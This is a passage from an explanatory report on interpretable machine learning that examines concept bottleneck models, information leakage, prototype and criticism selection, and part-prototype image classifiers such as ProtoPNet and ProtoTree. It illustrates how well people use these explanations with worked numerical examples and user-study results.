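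### Screen doors and bathrooms

Even a short list of concepts is misleading if the model doesn't use them. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "screen door" suggests that the network recognises those objects and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether this is plausible by training simple classifiers to detect the concepts. They scored each classifier by normalised average precision, which is higher when the classifier ranks examples that contain the concept above those that don't, and which adjusts for how common the concept is.

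Bathrooms had a detection score of 43.3%. The five most important concepts in one explanation of bathrooms were all harder to detect: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Across the whole collection, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. A network that can barely detect screen doors is unlikely to use them to identify bathrooms. More probably, screen doors and bathrooms are both associated with something else in the picture, such as tiles.

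The gap was even wider for birds, with a median of 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. Koh and colleagues reported models that got only 3% of concepts wrong, but they had retrained the whole network on birds and cleaned the labels by species, while Ramaswamy and colleagues put a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose network. The cleaned labels may also have made the task easier, because a network that recognises a crow can then infer black wings without detecting them, whereas the explanation implies that it infers the species from features such as the wings.

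### The same network, two sets of labels

Methods that attach concepts to a trained network need a *probe dataset*, a collection of images with concept labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
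| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, street light | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag | Microphone, book, paper |

Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why one cornfield explanation mentions a dog. Pascal's bedroom images are often close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

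TCAV's directions also changed with the dataset. The researchers compared the two directions for each of 32 concepts by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was below 0.1, although each direction detected its concept well in its own dataset. So "chair" on a screen can refer to two almost unrelated directions in the network, depending on which photographs someone labeled. The reader has no way to notice this, whereas anyone could see that the screeners' "family has been involved with the courts" came from certain codes in the record.

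### What a score can carry besides its concept

A concept bottleneck model does not need the probe dataset because it learns its concepts during training. Its weakness is that a concept score between 0 and 1 can encode more than one fact.

Suppose a model has only the concept "black wings" and must distinguish crows from ravens. Both have black wings, so a yes-or-no value for the concept can't separate them. However, g might learn to output 0.95 for crows and 0.80 for ravens, which f can separate with a threshold of 0.9. The explanation is "black wings" in both cases and doesn't show the real difference. If a birdwatcher corrects the raven's 0.80 to 1 because its wings are black, the model changes its answer to crow.

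This is *information leakage*. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as I(Y; ĉ | c), the information that the graded scores ĉ give about the label Y to someone who already knows the yes-or-no concepts c. In the example, ĉ fully identifies the bird even though c gives no information about which bird it is.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found evidence of leakage by training models with a single concept. A jointly trained model predicted the target far better than a model given the concept's true value, which should be impossible if the first model's concept score contained only the concept. Independently and sequentially trained models performed about as well as the model given the true value. But sequentially trained models can also leak. *Towards learning to explain with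 concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test in which a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two uninformative concepts. It still achieves high accuracy because the graded scores preserve some of the image's structure.

The obvious remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. But rounding treats a wing that is 51% likely to be red the same as one that is certain to be red. The same paper warns that models which use a long list of numbers for each concept to gain accuracy may leak more than the original design.

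### Five concepts per class

Leakage grows with the number of concepts. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for an extreme case in which the "concepts" are random mixtures of a network's internal activations and mean nothing. If the network has d activations and the model uses k random mixtures, a linear classifier built on the mixtures can approximate one built directly on the activations with an expected squared error of at most

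λₘₐₓ(1 − k/d)‖w‖²

Here w holds the original classifier's weights, and λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as k grows and reaches zero when k equals d. With 512 activations, 256 meaningless concepts halve the bound and 512 lose nothing. A developer could give these meaningless concepts names such as "red wing" and "hooked beak" and still report excellent accuracy.

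Srivastava and colleagues therefore limit the *number of effective concepts*, or NEC. It is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in f) / (number of classes)

This limits the size of each explanation but not the size of the vocabulary. Srivastava and colleagues used a limit of five concepts for their main test so that users could easily inspect every concept behind a decision. The table shows accuracy at that limit for random concepts and for their model, VLG-CBM, which learns concepts from labels that an object detector located in the images.

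| Task and underlying network | Random concepts | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object (CLIP) | 67.6% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, everyday images (CLIP) | 18.0% | 59.7% |
| 200 bird species (CLIP) | 25.4% | 60.4% |
| 200 bird species (ResNet-18) | 68.9% | 75.8% |

With the limit, random concepts score well below real ones in the first three rows, but in the last they come within seven points and even beat an earlier concept model, which reached 53.5%. A small NEC reduces leakage, but how much depends on the underlying network. If the network's activations separate the species well, five random mixtures per species apparently contain most of the information needed to classify them.

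The limit has a clearer benefit for the reader. Some methods use many concepts but display only the top five. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much predictions depend on those five by deleting all the other weights in several bird models. This changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions, but 49%, 81% and 98% of predictions in the three models without a limit. In two of those three models, the display would have left out concepts that decided the outcome for most birds. As with the apartment prices, the solution is to reduce the number of concepts the model uses, rather than just the number it displays.

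Even five well-chosen concepts can leak the class through their labels. When VLG-CBM's detector labels a photograph, it searches only for concepts on the list for that photograph's species. If "yellow beak" is listed for one species but not for another with an equally yellow beak, the concept acts as a label for the first species. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) raises this objection to class-dependent labels, though it also adopts a generalised version of NEC to control leakage and keep explanations concise.

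### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because nobody can label everything that matters. A model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people won't use it.

He reduced the 112 bird concepts to 22, and an independently trained model then identified only 47.6% of the species correctly. A second model, which had the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled activations that could encode any information, reached 73.3%. The unlabelled activations would normally make the concepts irrelevant, so he added a training penalty for wrong species predictions when the model receives all the true concepts. Correcting concepts then improved the second model's predictions, whereas corrections had almost no effect without the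 penalty.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts miss and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. The leaky model also weighted its concepts much as the strict one did. Of the five largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared about as many (4.5).

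This is a good argument for keeping corrections in an accurate model, but a weaker one for calling that model equally interpretable. Accuracy rose by 26 points, so the 500 nameless activations must decide a large share of cases, however small their individual weights. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can explain itself fully with an incomplete list. Yet someone who knows the 22 concept scores can calculate the strict model's output exactly, even when that output is wrong, which they can't do with the leaky model. A birdwatcher who only wants to correct mistakes is better off with the leaky model, but an auditor who needs to reproduce its decisions is not. The paper's evidence comes from automatic measures, so it doesn't show how well either person would do.

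### What people see in a concept

All of this assumes that people understand a concept as the model's developers intended. When a concept has no name and is shown as a set of images, as in self-explaining networks, they also have to work out which differences between the images matter.

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 people and a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. The AI explained each decision with five image snippets that supposedly represented what it had detected. For a scene of someone walking on the tracks, the snippets might all show people walking on tracks. They might instead show people doing various things on the tracks, suggesting that the AI had detected the more general concept of a person on the tracks, or only people standing there, suggesting that it had misidentified the action.

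Participants rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100, in 60 scenes each.

| Snippets | Position relative to the tracks | Action | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Same as in the scene | Same | 62.8 |
| Generalising | Same | Varied | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | Same | The same wrong one each time | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | Varied | Same | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | None | Varied; only clothing or the like matched | 31.9 |

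Müller expected people to rate generalising concepts as highly as precise ones and higher than concepts with a wrong action. Instead, people rated them lower than precise ones and no differently from those with a wrong action. People did notice when the position was wrong, and position matters far more than action for danger.

Participants seem to have treated any mismatch with the scene as a small fault, whether it came from a broader idea or from an error. They may have paid little attention to actions. When they named the concepts in their own words, 94% of the names for generalising concepts mentioned the position and only 37% mentioned an action. However, the higher scores for precise concepts suggest that at least some participants took actions into account.

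The participants came from a university's volunteer pool, and train drivers might judge the scenes differently. The instructions also let people decide for themselves what counted as doing the job well. Still, the result is a problem for methods that explain a concept only through examples, because a wider range of examples conveys a general idea better but also makes readers more likely to rate the model lower. A written name such as "person on the tracks" might prevent this, but Müller's participants had to supply the names themselves, and some almost never mentioned what the people in the pictures were doing.

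## Whole cases as prototypes

Müller's participants had to guess what five image snippets had in common. A reader given a whole case as an explanation has more to guess, because any part of it could be the reason for the comparison. Some methods choose typical cases and leave the reader to guess which features matter. Others also mark those features or add untypical cases for contrast.

### Typical members and remembered cases

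The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. In *Family Resemblances* (1975), Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of things such as fruits and vehicles. The items people judged most typical were those that shared the most attributes with the rest of their category.

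Prototype theory grew out of this work. It compares a new case with a summary of each category, so it can give a different answer from exemplar theory, which compares the case with remembered members. Suppose a doctor remembers two high-risk patients, with potassium values of 2.5 and 6.5, and several healthy patients with values close to 4.2. The high-risk patients average 4.5, so a new patient with a value of 4.4 is closer to the high-risk average than to the healthy average, even though the remembered patients with the closest values are all healthy.

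In *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer reported evidence that people use exemplars to classify. Their participants found it easier to learn an item that closely resembled other members of its category than one nearer to the category's average.

A developer who uses real cases as prototypes can avoid the potassium problem by showing two high-risk patients, one with low potassium and one with high potassium. A single typical case per group would hide that there are two kinds of high-risk patient.

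### Three ingredients of a chilli recipe

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a method that sorts cases into clusters and finds a prototype for each. It also marks the subset of features that matter for each cluster, called its *subspace*. Kim and colleagues compare this to taking advice from a moviegoer who likes the same horror films as you, whatever they think of cartoons. In a collection of recipes, the method found a cluster with "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chilli powder and tomato as the marked ingredients.

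The model treats the members of a cluster as loose copies of its prototype. For each feature, it gives every possible value v the weight

g(v) = λ(1 + c · 1[the feature is marked and the prototype has value v])

where the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The constant c sets how closely members copy the prototype. With λ = 1 and c = 50, which Kim and colleagues used for their tests on images and text, the prototype's value for a marked feature has a weight of 51 and any other value has a weight of 1. If the feature is whether a recipe contains beer, a member of the chilli cluster therefore contains it with an average probability of 51/52, or 98%, before the model takes the data into account. For an unmarked ingredient, "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

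The table applies these probabilities to an invented recipe with chilli powder, tomato and beans. The cake cluster is also invented, with flour, sugar and egg as its marked ingredients.

| Ingredient | In the new recipe | Probability in the chilli cluster | Probability in the cake cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli powder | Yes | 51/52 | 1/2 |
| Tomato | Yes | 51/52 | 1/2 |
| Beer | No | 1/52 | 1/2 |
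| Flour | No | 1/2 | 1/52 |
| Sugar | No | 1/2 | 1/52 |
| Egg | No | 1/2 | 1/52 |
| Beans | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Multiplying down the columns shows that the chilli cluster is 51 × 51, or about 2,600, times as likely as the cake cluster to produce this recipe. The chilli cluster has one mismatch, the missing beer, while the cake cluster has three. Beans make no difference because neither cluster marks them.

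The developer chooses the number of clusters. The method then starts from a random guess and repeatedly updates the cluster assignments, prototypes and marks, each based on the others. The marks tend to fall on features whose values are similar throughout a cluster, including the absence of something. In a collection of handwritten digits, one area marked for the digit 7 was the empty space on the left where a 9 would have its loop. Without the mark, a reader would probably notice only the strokes.

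A case can also draw on several prototypes. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which proposes a competing method, explains that one setting of the Bayesian Case Model controls whether it does. With a value of 0.01, a single prototype accounts for each case. With a value of 1, a patient's age might come from one former patient and her blood pressure from another, so the reader has more prototypes to look at.

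The prototypes describe clusters in the data, and Kim and colleagues used a second model to turn the clusters into predictions. A prototype doesn't show what that second model does.

### 165 correct answers against 137

Kim and colleagues tested the recipe prototypes on 24 people. Each person read the ingredients of 16 recipes, without names or instructions, and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For eight recipes, participants saw the ingredients of a prototype for each cluster. For the other eight, the clusters came from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older method that describes a cluster by how probable each ingredient is. Participants saw each LDA cluster's most probable ingredients, in the same number as the corresponding prototype had. Half the participants started with the prototypes and half with LDA.

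People answered 85.9% of questions correctly with prototypes and 71.3% with LDA. They took about 32 seconds per question, with no significant difference between the two. They also did not rate the prototypes significantly higher, so they seem not to have noticed that the prototypes helped them.

Both lists were equally long, so the number of ingredients can't explain the result. One plausible reason is that a prototype's ingredients all belong to one real dish, while a list of probable ingredients may mix ingredients from several dishes. Kim and colleagues point out that LDA treats features as independent, so with pictures of faces it could easily combine eyes and a nose that would overlap.

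The participants saw the prototypes without the marks, so the experiment doesn't show whether marking the important ingredients helps. The published test statistic, 12.15, matches a calculation that treats all 384 answers as independent, with 165 of 192 correct for prototypes and 137 of 192 for LDA. Each person gave 16 of those answers, so the p-value is only approximate.

Recipes are also an easy case for prototypes, because many people can recognise a chilli from its ingredients and remember it as one dish, which makes it a chunk in Miller's sense. Few people could do the same with a former patient's blood results.

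### Matching the proportions of a collection

Older clustering methods such as k-medoids used real cases as cluster centres, as the survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) notes. People tend to over-generalise from typical cases, so *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presented a method, MMD-critic, to show what those cases leave out. It first selects prototypes and then *criticisms*, cases that the prototypes represent badly.

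MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of cases differ. If the data contain n cases x and the developer has chosen m prototypes z, its square is

MMD² = (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(zᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k measures the similarity of two cases and each sum covers all pairs. In words, it is the average similarity among the prototypes, minus twice the average similarity between prototypes and data, plus the average similarity within the data. The last term is the same for any choice of prototypes. A good set of prototypes therefore resembles the data closely without containing too many cases that resemble each other.

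MMD-critic searches for prototypes greedily. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes, the search starts with an empty list, tries every case and adds the one that reduces MMD² most. It repeats this step until it has as many prototypes as the developer asked for.

Suppose a collection has ten photographs of aeroplanes, six in the sky, three on a runway and one on a white background. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 for two photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The average similarity within the data is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46.

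| Prototypes | Similarity among prototypes | Similarity to the data | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Sky, runway | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Sky, runway, another sky | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The third choice, a second plane in the sky, is surprising because a reader would learn more from the white background. But MMD-critic selects prototypes to match the proportions of the collection, which has six sky photographs, three runway photographs and one with a white background. Two sky photographs and one runway photograph are closer to those proportions than one of each kind, which would give an MMD² of 0.127, so three prototypes can show a reader only two kinds of picture.

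Greedy search doesn't always find the best set. In lecture slides of the same title, Szabó (2017) gives conditions under which it achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of the objective, which is a rescaled version of MMD². One condition is that different cases must be barely similar to each other. With ten cases, the similarity of any two must be at most 1/1,177 of a case's similarity to itself, and with 1,000 cases at most about a billionth. The aeroplane example breaks this condition, but the search still finds the best set of three. The guarantee also applies only to the value of the objective, not to how well people understand the result.

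### Adding cases that the prototypes miss

To find criticisms, MMD-critic takes each case's average similarity to the data and subtracts its average similarity to the prototypes. With the three prototypes above, the result is 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 for a plane in the sky, 0.3 − 0.33 = −0.03 for one on a runway, and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the one on a white background. The method selects the largest differences in either direction, so it picks the plane on the white background. A further term in the formula favours criticisms that differ from each other, so that the reader isn't shown several nearly identical cases.

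The survey *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives a real example from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The criticisms for aeroplanes had white backgrounds or unusual shapes. A reader can tell from the contrast that most planes in the collection are in the sky and look like passenger aircraft. Criticisms can thus partly replace the marks in the Bayesian Case Model, because they draw attention to what the typical cases share, but they also give the reader more pictures to look at.

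MMD-critic also describes data, though Kim and colleagues suggest that using a similarity measure from a trained model could reveal something about that model. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) applies this idea to random forests, which combine many decision trees, and finds prototypes and criticisms in tables of medical and credit data. The criticisms were more unusual than the prototypes, as intended, but this was measured only with calculated scores.

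### Three people in a pilot study

Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic in a pilot study with three people, who answered 21 questions each. For each one, they assigned a new image to one of two groups after seeing either all the images in each group, only the prototypes, the prototypes and criticisms, or a small random sample. One participant wrote that having prototypes and criticisms caused "less confusion from trying to discover hidden patterns in a ton of images".

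NIPS, which accepted the paper in 2016, published the peer reviews. According to two reviewers, people classified images best with both prototypes and criticisms, though one adds that they were slower. The other says that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. A third reviewer objects that the paper doesn't compare MMD-critic with existing methods for finding outliers. The study had only three participants, so it could not have settled these questions.

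A later comparison, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), found no benefit from the criticisms. The average score was 50.6% with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms and 53.2% with its prototypes alone. This difference is smaller than the reported spread of about 3.2 points for each average, so the criticisms may have had no effect. The highest score, 57.1%, came from another way of choosing both kinds of example. Its prototypes were images that the classifier still recognised after ten small changes meant to mislead it, and its criticisms were images that the classifier got wrong after one such change. This method selects images by how hard they are to classify, rather than by how common they are in the collection, as MMD-critic does.

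### Forty columns or three

People can take in a photograph quickly, but they have to read a table row value by value. The hospital prototype from the beginning of this report was a former patient's record with 40 values, so a clinician comparing a new patient with it has to read 80. Suppose the two patients agree on 25 of the 40 values, and the model matched them on only three of those. There are 2,300 ways to choose three values out of 25, and the record doesn't show which three the model used.

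If the prototype marks the three columns, the clinician can see the reason for the match by reading six values. The table shows how the numbers grow when the explanation has several prototypes.

| Prototypes | Values to read in whole rows | Values to read with three marked columns per prototype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 6 |
| 4 | 200 | up to 24 |
| 10 | 440 | up to 60 |

Ten marked prototypes require less reading than a single unmarked one. The figures in the last column are upper limits because different prototypes may mark the same columns.

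Marks make it easier to see why the model matched two patients, but they may make it harder to see why it shouldn't have. The new patient might have the same kidney values as the old one but also be pregnant, which is recorded in one of the 37 unmarked columns. A clinician who reads the whole row could notice this, but one who looks only at the marks probably won't, much as people who saw the apartment model's coefficients gave too little attention to the strange apartment. The unmarked columns could be shown in grey, though the clinician would still need a reason to look at them.

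### The argument for parts of rows

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, recommend building explanations from parts of rows. A *prototypical part* is a few columns with a range of values for each. In their example, a "luxury property" has an area of at least 250 square metres, is at most two kilometres from the centre and was built in 2020 or later. The Bayesian Case Model already did something similar for clusters, using the prototype's exact values instead of ranges.

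They base their case on Rosch's work on categories, Miller's work on memory, and Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. They expect people to recognise a coherent part quickly and to use slow thinking only for cases that look wrong. Their claims have different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support that Karolczak and Stefanowski cite |
|---|---|
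| People understand examples better than feature attributions and prefer them | A user study with images, text and audio |
| Parts of examples make a classifier easier to interpret | A user study of parts learned by classifiers |
| Parts of table rows reduce mental effort | Theories of memory and categorisation |
| A part that doesn't fit the reader's expectations prompts closer thought | Theory, and experiments with other ways of making people stop and think |

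Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that the benefits they infer from theory are "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings". They also say researchers working with tabular data still need to test how explanation size affects people's performance and response time. Few methods can yet find such parts in tabular data, which limits what anyone could have tested.

The theories give weaker support than the paper suggests. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that a row with hundreds of columns exceeds Miller's limit of about seven items, but a row stays on the screen, so the main problem with a long one is probably the time it takes to read. They also emphasise that rows, unlike images, can't be taken in at a glance, which is a reason to doubt that results from images will apply to tables.

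The "luxury property" is also, in effect, a named rule with three conditions. In the alien experiments, people were slower when an explanation named combinations of conditions. A part like this might be easier to use than "windy" because its name is familiar and its values often occur together in real data, but the reader still has to check three columns the first time. If the part has no name, the reader also has to think of one.

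Their argument about detecting faulty models is stronger because it doesn't depend on memory. Suppose a credit model has learned to predict risk from an applicant's ID number and the time of the application. A part made of just those two columns would immediately look absurd, but in a whole row of 40 columns they would look like ordinary administrative details.

Showing parts of cases instead of whole ones may also protect privacy. Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that showing a real person's complete record could reveal who that person is or that their data were used for training. They suggest using artificial prototypes, but users would then no longer see what happened to an actual patient.

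### Half marks for ten prototypes

Some researchers have turned the number of prototypes into a score without measuring how many people can use. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, present ProtoScore, an automatic evaluation of prototype methods that averages nine measures. One of them, compactness, depends only on the number of prototypes M:

compactness = exp(−0.08(M − 1))

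| Prototypes | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Monke and colleagues chose the factor 0.08 so that ten prototypes would get a mediocre score of about 0.5 and the scores for typical numbers of prototypes would spread over the range from 0 to 1. They justify this choice as balancing the score and cite no results from people. They used four prototypes in their main example, which classifies heartbeat recordings, because their experience suggested that four was a good compromise. They present ProtoScore as a way to select explanations for user studies and do not claim that it replaces those studies.

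The choice of factor can affect which method looks better. If nothing else changes, going from four prototypes to ten lowers compactness by 0.30 and the total score by about 0.03. That drop in total score is about the same as the difference between the best and worst of five versions of one method in the heartbeat example, which scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

Compactness also does not measure how much each prototype contains. A heartbeat recording is a long series of measurements, but a reader sees it as one curve. Four such curves have the same compactness as four patient records with 40 columns each, or four records with three marked columns each. ProtoScore has a separate measure of how hard prototypes are to understand, but it is based on how well they fit into distinct clusters. Monke and colleagues recommend supplementing it with user studies.

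The experiments described so far provide little evidence about the right number of prototypes. In the recipe experiment, the two kinds of list were equally long, and the pilot study compared all the images with a small selection but had only three participants. Psychologists have varied the number of examples more systematically. Donald Homa and colleagues (1973) taught people three categories of patterns, one with three examples, one with six and one with nine. People were better at classifying new patterns from the categories with more examples. A score that falls with each additional prototype can't reflect such a benefit. However, Homa's participants practised sorting the patterns until they had learned them, which a screener with five to ten minutes per case can't do.

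## Image parts as prototypes

When a whole photograph serves as a prototype, the reader has to guess which part of it matters. A *part-prototype* narrows the choice because it is only a small piece of a training image, such as the head of a woodpecker, that a model compares with pieces of a new image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that many later models build on. They wanted explanations like those of birdwatchers and doctors, who point to one part of an image and say what it resembles. ProtoPNet needs only a species label for each training photograph, whereas a concept bottleneck model also needs labels for the concepts.

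### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

ProtoPNet adds a layer of prototypes to an ordinary image network. It processes a new photograph in five steps.

1. The image network divides the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of at least 128 numbers, its features.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet calculates the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 patches by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
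3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity score, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

In an example from the paper, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 for resemblance to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 for resemblance to a prototype of its wing.

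Early in training, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any picture. Training moves each photograph's patches away from the prototypes of other species and brings at least one patch close to a prototype of the right species. ProtoPNet then *projects* each prototype, replacing its numbers with those of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. All later calculations use the new numbers, so a reader can look at the patch they came from. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the top two species' scores are far enough apart.

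Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for all others. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a bird gains few points for one species merely by not resembling another.

### A blackbird or a crow

The invented example below has two species with two prototypes each. The photograph shows a red-winged blackbird, ε is 0.0001, and each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1.

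| Prototype | Squared distance to the nearest patch | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbird's shoulder | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Blackbird's beak | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| **Blackbird total** | | **5.54** |
| Crow's wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Crow's beak | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| **Crow total** | | **3.73** |

The model gives the blackbird a probability of 86%. Anyone can check the addition, but looking at the pictures isn't enough to check the distances. The formula also gives the same change in squared distance far more weight when the match is close than when it is poor. Reducing the squared distance from 0.05 to 0.02 adds about 0.9 to the score, while reducing it from 1.03 to 1.00 adds less than 0.02.

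The bird model covers 200 species with ten prototypes each, so it has a vocabulary of 2,000 prototypes. An explanation usually shows only the ten for the predicted species. Those ten account for most of that species' score, but a reader who wants to know why the other 199 species scored lower would also need the remaining 1,990.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six underlying image networks. It was less accurate than the same network without prototypes in four cases, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and more accurate in the other two.

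### A path of at most nine decisions

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, a decision tree in which each test has one part-prototype. The model finds the image patch nearest to that prototype and uses exp(−distance) as the probability that the part is present.

During training, every photograph goes down both branches, with different weights. If the distance is 0.2 for a red chest and 0.5 for a black wing, the probabilities are 82% and 61%, so the end point for birds with both parts gets a weight of 0.82 × 0.61, or about 50%. The prediction is a weighted average over all end points. In use, the model can instead follow a single path, treating a part as present if its probability is above 50%. This gave the same species as the full calculation for 98.7% of test photographs.

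The bird tree started with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed end points that barely favoured any species, along with the tests that led only to them. This left about 202 prototypes and hardly changed the accuracy. A path through the tree has 8.3 tests on average and nine at most. For example, a path might identify a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

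The tree makes the vocabulary ten times smaller, but it shortens the explanation only from ten units to about eight. Each unit also matters more, because one wrong turn in the tree leads to a different set of species, while one strange match among ProtoPNet's ten may hardly affect the total. The path also doesn't show how close each decision was, since a black wing with a probability of 61% counts as present just like one with 99%.

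ProtoTree identified 82.2% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. The tree may not be the reason, because ProtoTree's image network was first trained on photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet's was first trained on everyday images. On cars, where both networks were first trained on everyday images, the difference was only half a percentage point.

Some of the tests reveal biases. One distinguishes a grey catbird from a black tern by a green leaf, because terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. A reader can spot this easily, which is an advantage over a model that outputs only a score for "catbird".

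### Sharing prototypes between species

Many bird species have yellow feathers, but ProtoPNet learns a separate set of prototypes for each species. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which lets species share prototypes. For the birds, it has a pool of 202 prototypes, and each species has ten slots. Each slot starts with a nearly equal mixture of all the prototypes, and training gradually shifts the mixture until a single prototype fills the slot. A penalty discourages a species from using the same prototype twice. With the same underlying network, ProtoPool was slightly more accurate than ProtoPNet (80.3% against 79.5%) with far fewer prototypes.

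Rymarczyk and colleagues object to ProtoTree's use of absent parts as evidence. A bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings could be a sparrow or any of many other species. ProtoPool's explanations therefore contain only parts that count in favour of a species.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score so that prototypes focus on small, distinctive areas instead of the background. It subtracts the average score across the photograph from the highest score. A striped wing with a highest score of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 gets 5.58, while a patch of sky that matches everywhere scores close to zero. In a study with 40 people, the resulting prototypes scored 3.66 out of 5 for how salient the highlighted feature was, compared with 2.87 for ProtoTree's and 2.85 for ProtoPool's without the change. However, a salient feature isn't necessarily one that people understand, and the study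 didn't test whether they could use it.

PIP-Net, by Nauta and other colleagues, does without a separate prototype layer. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains that each feature in the image network's last layer can become a prototype, so the number of features limits the vocabulary size. At each patch, PIP-Net scales the features so that they add up to 1. If one is close to 1, the others must be close to 0, which pushes each patch to match only one prototype. The model keeps each prototype's strongest match in the image and calculates the score of class c as

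Σ w_{c,k} s_k(x)

where s_k(x) is the strongest match of prototype k in image x and w_{c,k} is its weight. No weight can be negative, and training sets many of them to zero. A version in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, has 768 prototypes.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Explanation size | How the prototypes combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 2,000 | 10 for the predicted species | Weighted sum |
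| ProtoTree, birds | About 202 | 8.3 on average, 9 at most | Sequence of yes-or-no decisions |
| ProtoPool, birds | 202 | Up to 10 for the predicted species | Sum, with prototypes shared between species |
| PIP-Net, X-rays | 768 | Varies with the image and the weights | Sum of positive contributions |

### Fifty people per study

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments on whether people can use explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. Ramaswamy and colleagues later adapted the design for their experiment with 8, 16 and 32 concepts.

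Kim and colleagues had to simplify both models' explanations before showing them to participants. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes, each with its source photograph, a heat map, a score and a weight, for a total of 50 items. The simplified version kept mainly the pairs of matching patches. In pilot studies, the full ProtoTree overwhelmed people, so participants saw most of the path already completed and made only the last two decisions themselves.

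In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its incorrect ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. The presence of an explanation seems to have been enough to convince most participants.

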